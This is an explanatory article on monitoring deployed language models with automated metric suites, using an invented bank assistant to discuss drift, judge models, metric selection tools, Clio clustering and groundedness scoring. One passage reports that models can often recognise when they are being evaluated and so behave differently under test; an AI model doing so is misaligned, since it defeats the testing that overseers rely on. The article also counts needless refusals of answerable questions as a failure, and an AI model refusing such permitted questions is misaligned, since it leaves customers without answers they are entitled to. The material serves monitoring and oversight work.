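# Monitoring deployed language models with automated metric suites

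## What monitoring a deployed language model involves

Monitoring a deployed language model means measuring its behaviour while people use it, so that its operators can notice when quality falls and fix the cause. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Companies build these models into customer support, search and programming tools, and one product can handle far more conversations in a day than its staff could read. Operators therefore run a set of automated measurements, called a metric suite, on a sample of conversations at regular intervals and raise an alert when the results change.

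Conventional software monitoring concentrates on whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. Those measurements still matter, but they miss a kind of failure that is common in machine learning. A system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their relevance or safety deteriorates, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. For example, a well-formed response that states the wrong fee triggers no error code. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and response times.

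### The system around the model

An invented bank, with invented numbers, will make the arithmetic of monitoring concrete. The bank has a support assistant that answers customers' questions from its policy documents. It sends each request to a provider's language model rather than running its own. The requests go through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's.

When a customer types a question, the bank's software searches the policy documents for relevant passages (the retrieval step). It combines these passages with the question and a standing set of instructions, and sends this prompt to the provider. The model either returns an answer or calls a tool that hands the conversation to a human agent. A filter checks the answer for forbidden content before the customer reads it.

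The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. The bank samples 4,000 of them at random and scores each on 40 metrics, producing 160,000 scores a day. A conversation counts as a failure if a careful reviewer with the bank's current policy at hand would judge the answer wrong or unusable. The true failure rate is 2%, so there are 2,000 failures a day, about 80 of them in the sample. A real bank would have only an estimate of this rate from its metrics, but the example fixes the true value to show how far off such an estimate is.

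A fault in any part of this arrangement can give the customer a bad answer, so operators monitor the whole system, not just the model. Naveed and colleagues sort the parts into five layers. For the bank, these are the preparation of the policy documents, the path from prompt to answer, the use of tools over several steps, the servers, and the business setting in which customers act on what they read. A fault in one layer can affect another, as when a badly prepared document leads to a poor answer even though the model works properly. The review therefore recommends scoring retrieval separately from the text the model generates from the retrieved passages, because a single score for the final answer does not show whether the right passage was missing or the model misused it. None of the 94 sources describes monitoring across all five layers, and only eight cover four.

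### One conversation through the monitoring loop

Suppose a customer asks what the bank charges for withdrawing cash abroad. The fee rose last week, but the old fee table is still among the policy documents, and the system retrieves it. The model then gives the old fee in a polite answer.

The bank's software stores a trace of the interaction: the question, the retrieved passages, any tool calls, the answer, the timing, and the versions of the model, the prompt and the documents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing models that act through tools, defines a trace similarly and distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, an agent can confirm a flight booking that isn't in the airline's database, so some metrics need records from outside the conversation.

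When the day ends, a program draws the sample, which has a 4% chance of including the conversation about the cash fee. Then the metrics run. Some are simple computations, such as the response time or the share of conversations that end with a human agent. Others rely on a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Judge models are becoming more common partly because verified answers are scarce, as *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) observes of health care. In the bank's suite, one judge model checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer. It passes the cash fee conversation because the passages support the answer, even though the answer is wrong. A member of staff with the current fee table would fail it. Such a verdict from a person is called a human label. Operators compare automated scores with human labels to establish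 a metric's validity, or how well it tracks the failure they care about.

A single conversation is weak evidence of how the service is performing, so the bank combines the day's scores and compares them with scores from a reference window, a past period that serves as the baseline. It repeats the comparison for slices of traffic, such as one language or one product. The old fee table affects only questions about cards, so the share of customers who ask for a human agent barely changes across all traffic. In the card slice it rises well above its earlier level, and the software sends an alert.

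The choice of baseline affects which changes the comparison can reveal. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of a model's responses and measuring its distance D from a reference, either the previous period's distribution, D(pₜ, pₜ₋₁), or that of a fixed starting point, D(pₜ, p₀). Suppose the bank's failure rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. After 60 days it has gone from 2% to 5%, but each daily change is small, so only the fixed baseline makes the rise clear. However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated. Once the bank has launched new products, the comparison will also pick up differences that the assistant didn't cause.

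After the alert, an engineer opens traces from the card slice, compares the answers with the passages and finds the outdated table. If nothing relevant had changed, the alert would have been a false alarm. The engineer deletes the table, retests the assistant and makes a canary release, sending a small share of traffic to the repaired version before everyone receives it. The failed conversations go into the bank's collection of test questions. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* similarly recommends using production logs in the next round of validation.

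Naveed and colleagues divide this cycle into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. In the systems they reviewed, software does most of the observing, detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the defining, investigating and repairing. Defining happens before any trace exists, and it matters a good deal because the same score can trigger an alert under one threshold and baseline but not under another.

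### Why tests before release are not enough

Before release, the bank uses offline evaluation, running a fixed set of prompts outside live traffic and grading the answers. According to Anthropic, such tests are reproducible, can run after every software change, and expose no customer to a bad answer. They also create false confidence when the prompts do not resemble real use. Live monitoring captures real use, but customers encounter problems before the operator learns of them, and live questions have no answer key.

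Customers and their circumstances change after testing ends. A change over time in a deployed system's inputs, outputs or quality is called drift. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish data drift from concept drift in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review that treats monitoring as an extension of testing. Data drift is a shift in the inputs. For example, the bank launches a mortgage, and customers send many questions about it that no test prompt anticipated. Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and correct output. For example, if the bank has changed its cash fee in the past month, the same question about the fee now has a different correct answer.

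A language model's answers also vary by chance. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software usually picks among them at random, so the same question can get a good answer now and a bad one a minute later. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task. Its probability of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Rare faults are even harder to catch. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000 and the bank runs 500 representative test prompts once each, the probability that the test misses it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In live traffic, the same fault would affect about 100 customers a day.

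The provider can also change the system while the bank's code stays the same. It runs the model on its own servers, so it can replace the model, alter its settings or update the serving software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners find it difficult to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. Offline evaluation therefore remains useful after release. If the bank reruns its fixed prompts every night, a lasting change in the score cannot come from a change in what customers ask.

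Another weakness of tests is that some models may behave differently in them than in use. Rao and colleagues cite work by Needham and others in which language models could often recognise that they were being evaluated. Adding prompts to the test set would not solve this problem if the new prompts also look like tests.

### What the provider, the bank and outsiders can see

The provider can see the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the version in service, the state of its servers and, within the limits of contracts and privacy law, incoming requests. It cannot tell on its own that the bank's fee table is out of date, or that a customer phoned the next morning to complain. Rao and colleagues, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, say that developers often do not know how customers use their models unless the deploying business monitors this and reports back.

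The bank can see the full conversations, its own instructions and documents, the output of its filters and how its customers behave afterwards. It cannot inspect the weights or the provider's servers, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* notes that a model's training data are typically opaque to the institutions that deploy it. If the bank's scores fall overnight and nothing on its own side has changed, it can suspect a change on the provider's side but has to ask the provider to confirm it.

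Outsiders, such as researchers, journalists and customers, can question the assistant directly or through the provider's paid API and compare its answers over time. They cannot see other people's conversations, the internal version records or the true failure rate unless someone publishes them.

More sharing would help all of them, but there are legal and commercial obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops observed that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

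### NIST AI 800-4

The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is a broad survey of the difficulties practitioners face. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, during the post-deployment period, which begins once a system is at least partly in operation. The measurement must concern the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes economic trends and adoption rates. A metric suite is therefore only one form of monitoring in NIST's sense, alongside field studies and the collection of incident reports.

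NIST staff began by drafting a set of categories from 23 papers, with some suggestions from three language models prompted with the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, attended by 33 federal employees, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives the number of outside experts as about 200, and its appendix gives a total of over 250 participants. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. NIST made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. The method is well suited to identifying problems that practitioners run into, but it cannot measure how common each problem is, because the participants were not a random sample of the organisations that run AI systems.

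Six categories of monitoring came out of this work. Applied to the bank, they look as follows.

| Category | NIST's question, in short | Possible measurement at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that agree with current policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response time; failed calls to the provider |
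| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Share of customers who ask for a human agent |
| Security | Does the system withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Share of loan answers that carry a required warning |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Change in debt among customers who took its advice |

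Traces give the bank most of the information it needs for the functionality and operational rows, but very little for the last row, because a customer's debts develop over months and outside the conversation.

The report's most consistent finding is that practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring products on the market, and what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. For functionality, Rao and colleagues found more uncertainty about how to measure things than about what to monitor. Teams had trouble setting baselines and thresholds, and the correct answers needed to check live outputs were often late, costly or unavailable. For compliance, the main uncertainty was what to monitor.

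Part of the reason is that the right measurement depends on the use. Checking answers against a current fee table is a sensible test of the bank's assistant but is irrelevant to a program that summarises medical notes. Workshop participants said that they can't build monitoring tools for several teams to share because each use needs its own logic for computing metrics.

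## Choosing what to measure

Research papers on text generation usually don't explain why they use a particular metric. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 110 papers presented at two conferences in 2023 and found more than 630 uses of an automatic metric. For 486 of these, or 76.9%, the paper gave no rationale. The papers justified another 65 by pointing to earlier work, and only five by citing evidence that the metric correlates with human judgement. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Litmus*, cite this finding to argue that operators of deployed systems need clearer goals, but because it covers research papers, it is only indirect evidence about how companies choose their metrics.

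Part of the problem seems to be that people pick metrics before deciding what they want to know. Schmidtová and colleagues blame unclear goals for the habit of reporting a "kitchen sink" of doubtful metrics, citing *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Blodgett and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 85% of survey participants used automatic metrics always or often. Many interviewees also used them to decide which models would go on to human evaluation, so a poor metric could prevent the evaluations that would have shown its flaws.

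The bank has to test candidate metrics on its own conversations, because a metric that worked well elsewhere may not work well there. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) compared 21 automatic metrics and found that they reflected human judgements only weakly, and that their performance depended on the data and the system.

### From components to candidate metrics

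A more defensible list of metrics starts from the ways the system can fail. The bank's team maps the components, from the policy documents to the final filter, and writes down how each could fail without producing an error message. The documents may include an outdated fee table. Retrieval may return a passage about the wrong kind of account. The model may leave out a condition, or refuse a question that the documents answer. The handover tool may send a customer to a queue that has closed for the day, and the filter may block a harmless answer.

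The team then ranks these failures by multiplying how often each occurs by how much harm it does. Suppose that 900 of the 2,000 daily failures are needless refusals and 300 are answers based on outdated documents. If the bank considers an outdated answer five times as harmful as a refusal, outdated answers rank first, with a score of 1,500 against 900. These frequencies are guesses until the team has read some traces, so it will have to revise the ranking. The method works badly for rare disasters because their frequency is so hard to estimate. Nobody can say whether the assistant will reveal one customer's balance to another once in five years or once in fifty, and the bank should watch for that failure whatever its rank.

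Next, the team proposes at least one metric for each high-ranking failure, measured as close as possible to the component where the failure starts. For the old fee table, the team checks the version of each retrieved document as well as the final answer. The team then tests the proposed metrics and drops those that add nothing.

### Criteria for keeping a metric

Validity comes first, because a metric that doesn't track the failure is useless however little it costs to run. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures validity as agreement with human ratings, using Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, τ = (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs of outputs that the metric and the human raters rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the metric does no better than chance.

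A metric should also respond when quality falls and stay put when it doesn't. Ryan and colleagues test this by altering outputs on purpose. A language model thinks up ways to make the outputs of a given task worse and applies them. A fixed set of harmless changes, such as synonyms and reordering, produces versions of equal quality. With N outputs and scores scaled to a common range, they define:

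- sensitivity = the share of the N outputs whose degraded version scores lower than the original
- stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |score of the original − score of the harmless version|

The metrics that Ryan and colleagues built had sensitivities of 81.0% to 97.8% on three datasets, compared with about 50% for a metric that assigns scores at random.

The other criteria concern the suite as a whole. Coverage is the share of the listed failures that at least one metric addresses. Redundancy is the share of metric pairs that measure substantially the same thing. Cost depends mostly on the judge models, because each metric that needs one adds 4,000 model calls a day at the bank. Somebody must also be ready to act when a score changes. The bank has no reason to raise an alert about a drop in readability if nobody can say what they would do about it.

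AutoMetrics, a tool by Ryan and colleagues, automates part of this selection when some human ratings are available. It generates 17 candidate metrics that use a judge model, adds existing ones from a bank of 48, and narrows the pool to the 30 most relevant to the task. A regression then weights the candidates by how well they predict the ratings. By default, the tool keeps five metrics and writes a report on them. The best number varied by dataset, so five was a compromise between cost and performance.

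With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, the resulting metric agreed with human raters better than the alternatives did on all five test tasks. The agreement was still modest. τ ranged from 0.145 for code completion to 0.382 for product descriptions, which means the metric and the raters ordered about 57% to 69% of pairs the same way. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, τ for travel planning was slightly negative.

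The regression also does little to prevent redundancy among the chosen metrics. It finds the weights w that maximise cov(Xw, y)², where X holds the standardised metric scores and y the human ratings. With a single component, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, each metric's weight is proportional to its own covariance with the ratings. Two near-copies of a good metric therefore both get high weights, and both can end up among the five. An operator has to compare the metrics with one another separately.

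### Litmus: metrics from source code and questions

A new system has no human ratings, and AutoMetrics scores only the final output. Gupta and colleagues designed Litmus to produce metrics for every stage of a system without labels.

Litmus first scans the source code and records which functions call which. A language model turns this into a diagram of components, with notes on what each does and how it might fail, and another pass checks the diagram against the code. For a system that sorts clients' accounts into categories, the diagram had eight components, each rated for its risk of silent failure. The component that reads in the accounts was rated low, while the three that assign categories and the one that coordinates them were rated high.

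Code shows where something can go wrong, but often not what the operators would count as wrong. Litmus therefore generates up to three questions per component for the operators and records which decision depends on each answer. One such question concerned a program that answers scientific questions and sometimes replies that the evidence is insufficient. If the operators regard these replies as successes, an alert should fire when their rate falls, but if they regard them as failures, it should fire when the rate rises.

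The bank's assistant should refuse to give tax advice but should state the cash fee, so a higher overall refusal rate could be better or worse. The bank can solve this by counting only refusals of questions that its documents answer.

Once the answers are recorded as constraints, Litmus drafts metrics. A language model then reviews each metric on four points: whether the component can influence what the metric measures, when the score is meaningful, whether the necessary data exist, and whether a higher or lower score is better. For the scientific program, Litmus drafted 77 metrics. The reviewing model passed 36, flagged 10, rejected 11 and did not score the other 20. One rejected metric measured retrieval precision, but Litmus had attached it to a component that only extracts text from PDF files. Removing the 11 rejected metrics left coverage unchanged and cut redundancy from 0.024 to 0.016.

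Gupta and colleagues tested Litmus on the account-sorting program, the scientific one, and a program that rates risks for auditors. They compared it with AutoMetrics and with three versions of DynamicRubric, a method in which a judge model writes its own grading criteria. Coverage is the share of a fixed list of concerns that a method covers. The list has ten concerns for account sorting and six for each of the other programs. Validity here is Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation, between the combined score and a quality label for each of a program's outputs.

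| | Account sorting | Scientific questions | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs tested | 112 | 58 | 112 |
| Metrics from Litmus | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Coverage, Litmus / AutoMetrics | 0.80 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Coverage with eight metrics each | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Redundancy, Litmus / AutoMetrics | 0.02 / 0.14 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| Validity of Litmus (95% interval) | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.67) | 0.72 (0.43 to 0.93) | 0.39 (0.22 to 0.52) |
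| Validity of the best rival (95% interval) | 0.47 (0.32 to 0.60) | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.18 to 0.51) |

Low redundancy is the clearest result. The advantage in coverage comes partly from having more metrics, and with eight metrics each it remains only for account sorting. Litmus ranks first on validity for all three systems, but the intervals overlap on all three, including the scientific program, where Gupta and colleagues call the lead decisive. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but 58 outputs are few, and the gap depends on the method of calculation. When Gupta and colleagues correlated individual metrics with the labels instead of using one combined score, AutoMetrics reached 0.69 on the scientific program, against 0.72 for Litmus. But Litmus stayed first on that program when they replaced the judge model with either of two from OpenAI, and its correlation rose to 0.86.

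Gupta and colleagues could also compare only seven of the 39 metrics in the three portfolios with a quality label, so the validity figures don't cover most of them. Only one of the seven belonged to the scientific program, which is the only system with independent correct answers. A language model produced the labels for the two auditing systems, so any bias it shares with the judge could inflate the agreement. Gupta and colleagues wrote the lists of concerns used to measure coverage, and their firm uses Litmus in client projects. They state that this use does not show that Litmus is better than designing metrics by hand, and they have not tested whether the operators' answers improve the portfolio. Litmus's questions are therefore worth borrowing, although there is not yet good evidence that automated design beats a careful engineer.

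### Finding failures that nobody listed

Source code and interviews reveal only failures that a person has thought of, or a model has suggested, in advance. To find others, an operator can group real conversations by content and look for unexpected groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic does this for its Claude chat service.

Clio has a language model summarise attributes of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the embeddings into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a short description, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A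 run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the bank could cluster a full day's traffic instead of a 4% sample.

A metric that scores conversations one at a time can miss abuse that is visible only across many conversations. For example, one cluster Clio found contained requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. No individual request broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic removed.

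Clio can also expose faults in existing metrics. Anthropic runs classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the rate of flags in each cluster with a separate score for concerning content. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers examined the clusters where they diverged. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because a language model assigned the comparison score too, reviewers can use a divergence to find clusters to check, but they can't tell from it which measure is wrong.

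Because reading conversations at this scale raises privacy concerns, Clio has four layers of protection. It instructs the summarising model to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, instructs the model that describes the clusters to leave out private details too, and uses a final model to remove any description that still contains them. In the developers' own audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final check so that a small group of authorised staff can trace abuse to individual accounts.

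*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that these layered protections can fail, using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical conversations. Anthropic responded that it was exploring further safeguards. An outside audit it later commissioned identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker. According to Anthropic's *enabling independent research*, three outside institutions have run their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing the results with them.

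Clustering finds patterns across many conversations, so a rare event, such as a single case of extreme misuse, won't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio also analyses only the conversation, not what the user does next. For these reasons, the researchers treat its output as a lead to investigate.

The published results on usage exclude business customers, so the bank would have to cluster its own traffic. Suppose it finds several hundred conversations in which people ask how to close the account of a relative who has died, and the assistant gives the ordinary closing procedure. The team adds this to its list of failures, has staff read a sample of the traces, and proposes a metric if the failure is common or harmful enough.

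### Shared abilities or separate applications

Organisations that use one model for several purposes have to decide whether each purpose needs its own metric suite. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that hospitals should organise monitoring around capabilities that several applications share, such as summarising or translating. Older medical models each learned one task from one population, and their performance declined as patients changed, so it made sense to monitor each model separately. A general language model has no such defined training population, and a fault in how it summarises may show up in every application that uses it to summarise.

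In the proposal's hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to write summaries of hospital stays, consultation notes, and discharge instructions. Each application occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the cases from all three shows that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and one change to how the hospital prepares its inputs fixes them all.

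Pooling outputs across applications makes a fault easier to detect when the applications share it. Suppose three applications each have 1,000 checked outputs, and a shared fault raises their error rate from 1% to 1.5%. Each application then has 15 errors instead of 10, a rise of 1.6 standard deviations, which is easy to dismiss as chance. The pooled outputs have 45 errors instead of 30, a rise of 2.7 standard deviations.

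But pooling makes a local fault harder to detect. If the error rate doubles to 2% in one application and stays at 1% in the other two, the affected application has 20 errors instead of 10, a rise of 3.2 standard deviations. In the pooled data, the same ten extra errors are a rise of only 1.8 standard deviations. The bank's old fee table is a local fault, because it would not affect how well the provider's model summarises complaints.

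Another argument for separate monitoring is that an omission that hardly matters in a consultation note could be dangerous in discharge instructions, so a single standard for a good summary may fit neither. Even under the proposal, very risky uses, such as recommending treatment without a human check, need their own monitoring, and one repair may not work for every task. The proposal is also supported by an imagined case rather than a trial. Pooled scores are also hard to build if each use needs its own logic, as participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said.

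An organisation can measure by both application and capability with little extra work if it labels each score with the two. It can then pool metrics that mainly reflect the model, such as omissions in summaries, across applications, and keep metrics of documents, retrieval and tools separate for each application.

### Ten candidates at the bank

Suppose many of the bank's 40 metrics came with its monitoring software and nobody ever justified them. The team starts its review with ten metrics that cover answers to policy questions.

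For the degradation test, staff choose 200 conversations whose answers they have checked and found correct. They spoil 40 conversations in each of five ways: a wrong figure, a missing condition, a claim that the retrieved passages don't support, a needless refusal, or an outdated passage with an answer based on it. They also reword every original answer without changing its meaning. A good metric gives lower scores to the spoiled versions but not to the reworded ones.

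Deliberate damage may be easier to spot than real failures, so the team also needs human labels. The Litmus tests show why. Two versions of DynamicRubric scored 0.95 out of 1 for sensitivity to corrupted answers on the scientific questions, yet their scores had a slightly negative correlation with correctness on the real answers. (With OpenAI's models as judges, the correlation rose to between 0.56 and 0.75, so much of the fault lay with the judge.)

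Ryan and colleagues found that AutoMetrics improved little with more than about 80 human ratings. Eighty randomly chosen conversations would be too few for the bank, because at a failure rate of 2% they would contain 1.6 failures on average and have about a 20% chance (0.98⁸⁰) of containing none. The team therefore searches complaints and handovers for suspected failures until staff have confirmed 100, and adds 100 sound conversations. This set is suitable for comparing metrics but not for estimating how common failures are.

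| Candidate metric | Spoiled versions marked down (of 200) | Reworded versions marked down (of 200) | Correlation with staff verdicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with current policy (judge model) | 162 | 9 | 0.71 | Keep |
| Retrieved passages support the answer (judge model) | 87 | 7 | 0.41 | Keep |
| Share of sentences traceable to a passage | 79 | 21 | 0.38 | Drop |
| Retrieved passages come from current documents | 40 | 0 | 0.23 | Keep |
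| Assistant refuses a question that the documents answer | 39 | 1 | 0.29 | Keep |
| Overall quality from 1 to 5 (judge model) | 64 | 38 | 0.15 | Drop |
| Readability | 18 | 71 | 0.03 | Drop |
| Answer length | 79 | 94 | 0.06 | Drop |
| Customer asks for a human agent | not testable | not testable | 0.34 | Keep |
| Customer's tone at the end | not testable | not testable | 0.30 | Drop |

Length and readability are the first metrics to drop, because harmless rewording changes them more than real declines in quality do. The overall quality score is little better, since most refusals score low but polite answers that state the wrong fee score high.

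Keeping only the metrics with the highest totals would mislead the team. The check for current documents marks down only 40 spoiled versions, but those are all the versions with an outdated passage. The passage-support metric catches just one of them, as the cash fee conversation would suggest. When an answer disagrees with current policy but the passages fully support it, an engineer should check the documents or the retrieval step before blaming the model.

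To find duplicates, the team correlates the candidate metrics with one another. The share of traceable sentences correlates with passage support at 0.91 and catches almost no spoiled versions that passage support misses, so the team drops it. The customer's tone correlates at 0.84 with requests for a human agent, which are easier to count. The team cannot test tone or agent requests by altering stored answers, because no customer reacts to the altered text. Both metrics' correlations with the staff verdicts are probably inflated, since the team found many of the failures through complaints and handovers.

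Five metrics remain. Two of them need a judge model for every sampled conversation, or 8,000 calls a day, and the refusal metric needs one only when the assistant refuses. Each metric has someone to act on it. For example, the staff who maintain the documents handle outdated passages, and the engineers who write the standing instructions handle needless refusals. All 40 metrics keep running until the team has put the other 30 through the same tests. The team must also repeat the tests whenever it changes a judge model, because Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one model perform worse when run with another.

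## Scoring conversations automatically and correcting the scores

Each of the bank's metrics approximates a careful reviewer's verdict, and each kind of metric makes different errors. The bank has to know how often its judge model errs before it can estimate the failure rate from the share of flagged conversations.

### Five families of metrics

Rule checks apply a fixed pattern or condition to a trace and return yes or no. WhyLabs sells monitoring software, and its documentation, *LLM Monitoring Features*, describes patterns for finding credit card numbers, phone numbers and other personal data in prompts and answers. The bank can write similar rules to confirm that a tool call has all its fields, that a loan answer includes the required warning, or that no answer contains characters from an unexpected alphabet. Rules take so little compute that the bank can run them on all 100,000 daily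 conversations. But they match text without regard to meaning, so a rule for phone numbers flags the bank's own helpline, and a rule that looks for "I can't help with that" misses a refusal worded as "Your branch can tell you more."

Text statistics turn an answer into a number, such as its length or reading level. Embedding similarity compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings. Comparing the answer with the question can reveal off-topic replies, and comparing it with stock refusals can reveal refusals in new wording. Both methods run quickly on small machines, but neither can check facts. For example, an answer that gives a cash fee of 2% has almost the same embedding as one that gives 3%.

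WhyLabs' *7 Ways to Monitor Large Language Model Behavior* applies such metrics to answers that ChatGPT gave to the same 200 questions every day from 5 March to 9 April 2023. Between 23 and 24 March, the answers began to use fewer difficult words and to resemble refusals less and the questions more. Because the questions were fixed, the model or its settings had almost certainly changed. WhyLabs concluded that the answers had generally improved, but answers with easier words and fewer refusals can still contain more factual errors. Of the metrics used, overlap with human reference answers came closest to measuring correctness, and it stayed roughly constant overall.

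Trained classifiers learn a category from labelled examples and score how likely a text is to belong to it. Common categories are toxic language, negative sentiment and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads). Classifiers are usually much smaller than judge models and cost less to run. They do badly on text unlike their training examples, as when Anthropic's classifiers flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The operator also has to choose the score threshold for flagging a text. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false flags.

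A judge model takes a conversation and written instructions and returns a verdict or a score. It can apply almost any criterion the bank can put into words, but it is the most expensive automated option. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgements across five language models from 2026. At those prices, scoring 4,000 conversations a day on one metric would cost the bank about $1 to $29 a day, and more if the judge has to read long policy documents.

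User signals come from customers' behaviour: ratings, repeated questions and requests for a human agent. They cost almost nothing to collect, and they can reveal problems that no one thought to write a rule for. However, the customers who respond are not a random sample. Suppose 10% of customers leave a rating after a failed conversation and 3% do so otherwise. The bank then gets 200 ratings from failures and 2,940 from sound conversations, so failures make up 6.4% of rated conversations but only 2% of all conversations. Nor does a low rating always accompany a failure. The customer who got the old cash fee in a polite answer may give it full marks. (Providers also use ratings to train their models, which makes ratings less useful as an independent check.)

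*Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends combining the families in two tiers, with frequent automated screening followed by human review of the flagged cases. This uses staff time sensibly, but staff who read only flagged conversations never see the failures that the screening missed, so the bank also needs labels for some unflagged conversations.

### Scoring groundedness claim by claim

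Groundedness, also called faithfulness, is the extent to which the retrieved passages support an answer. A judge model usually measures it by splitting the answer into claims and checking each one against the passages.

Suppose the bank's assistant answers the question about cash withdrawals: "We charge 2% for withdrawing cash abroad, with a minimum of £3. You can withdraw up to £500 a day. Card payments abroad are free, and so are withdrawals at our partner banks." The system has retrieved the old fee table and the card terms.

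| Claim | Content of the retrieved passages | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing cash abroad costs 2% | Fee table: 2% | Yes |
| The minimum charge is £3 | Fee table: £3 | Yes |
| The daily limit is £500 | Card terms: £500 | Yes |
| Card payments abroad are free | Card terms: 1% charge | No |
| Withdrawals at partner banks are free | Nothing on partner banks | No |

The groundedness score is the share of claims that are supported, which here is 3/5 = 0.60. The score counts the two claims about the fee as supported even though the fee table is out of date.

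The score depends on how the judge divides the answer. If it treats the 2% fee and the £3 minimum as one claim, the score falls to 2/4 = 0.50 for the same text. Leaving out an important condition does not lower the score, because the method checks only the claims present. An answer with no claims, such as a refusal, has no score until the bank decides how to count it. Monitoring tools make these choices differently, so two tools can report different values under the same metric name.

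Averages also hide how many answers contain unsupported claims. If one answer in ten has one unsupported claim out of five and the rest are fully supported, the average score is 0.98. The bank therefore also records the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, which is 10% in this case.

Judges' scores vary somewhat from run to run on this kind of metric. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran each of its judge-based metrics, including faithfulness, ten times with GPT-4o mini on 200 instances per task. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

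### Writing a rubric

A judge model's rubric is the list of grading criteria in its prompt. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, compared its judge with human experts and found that a detailed rubric raised the correlation between their scores from 0.20 to 0.62. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently gave higher scores than the experts. A rubric can improve how a judge ranks answers and still leave its scores too high.

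Reference answers also help if they are correct, but a false one can be much worse than none. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to structured physics questions. Its average error was about 0.19 without a solution, 0.11 with a correct solution and 0.36 with a false one, compared with 0.05 between human markers. If the bank's judge is given the same outdated fee table as the assistant, it will mark the old fee as correct and may mark the right one as an error.

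Small changes in a rubric's wording can also shift the scores. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in a system from a change in its judge, created a harsher judge by instructing the same model, on the same scale from 0 to 4, to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Editing a rubric in effect changes the measuring instrument, so the traces should record the rubric's version next to the judge's.

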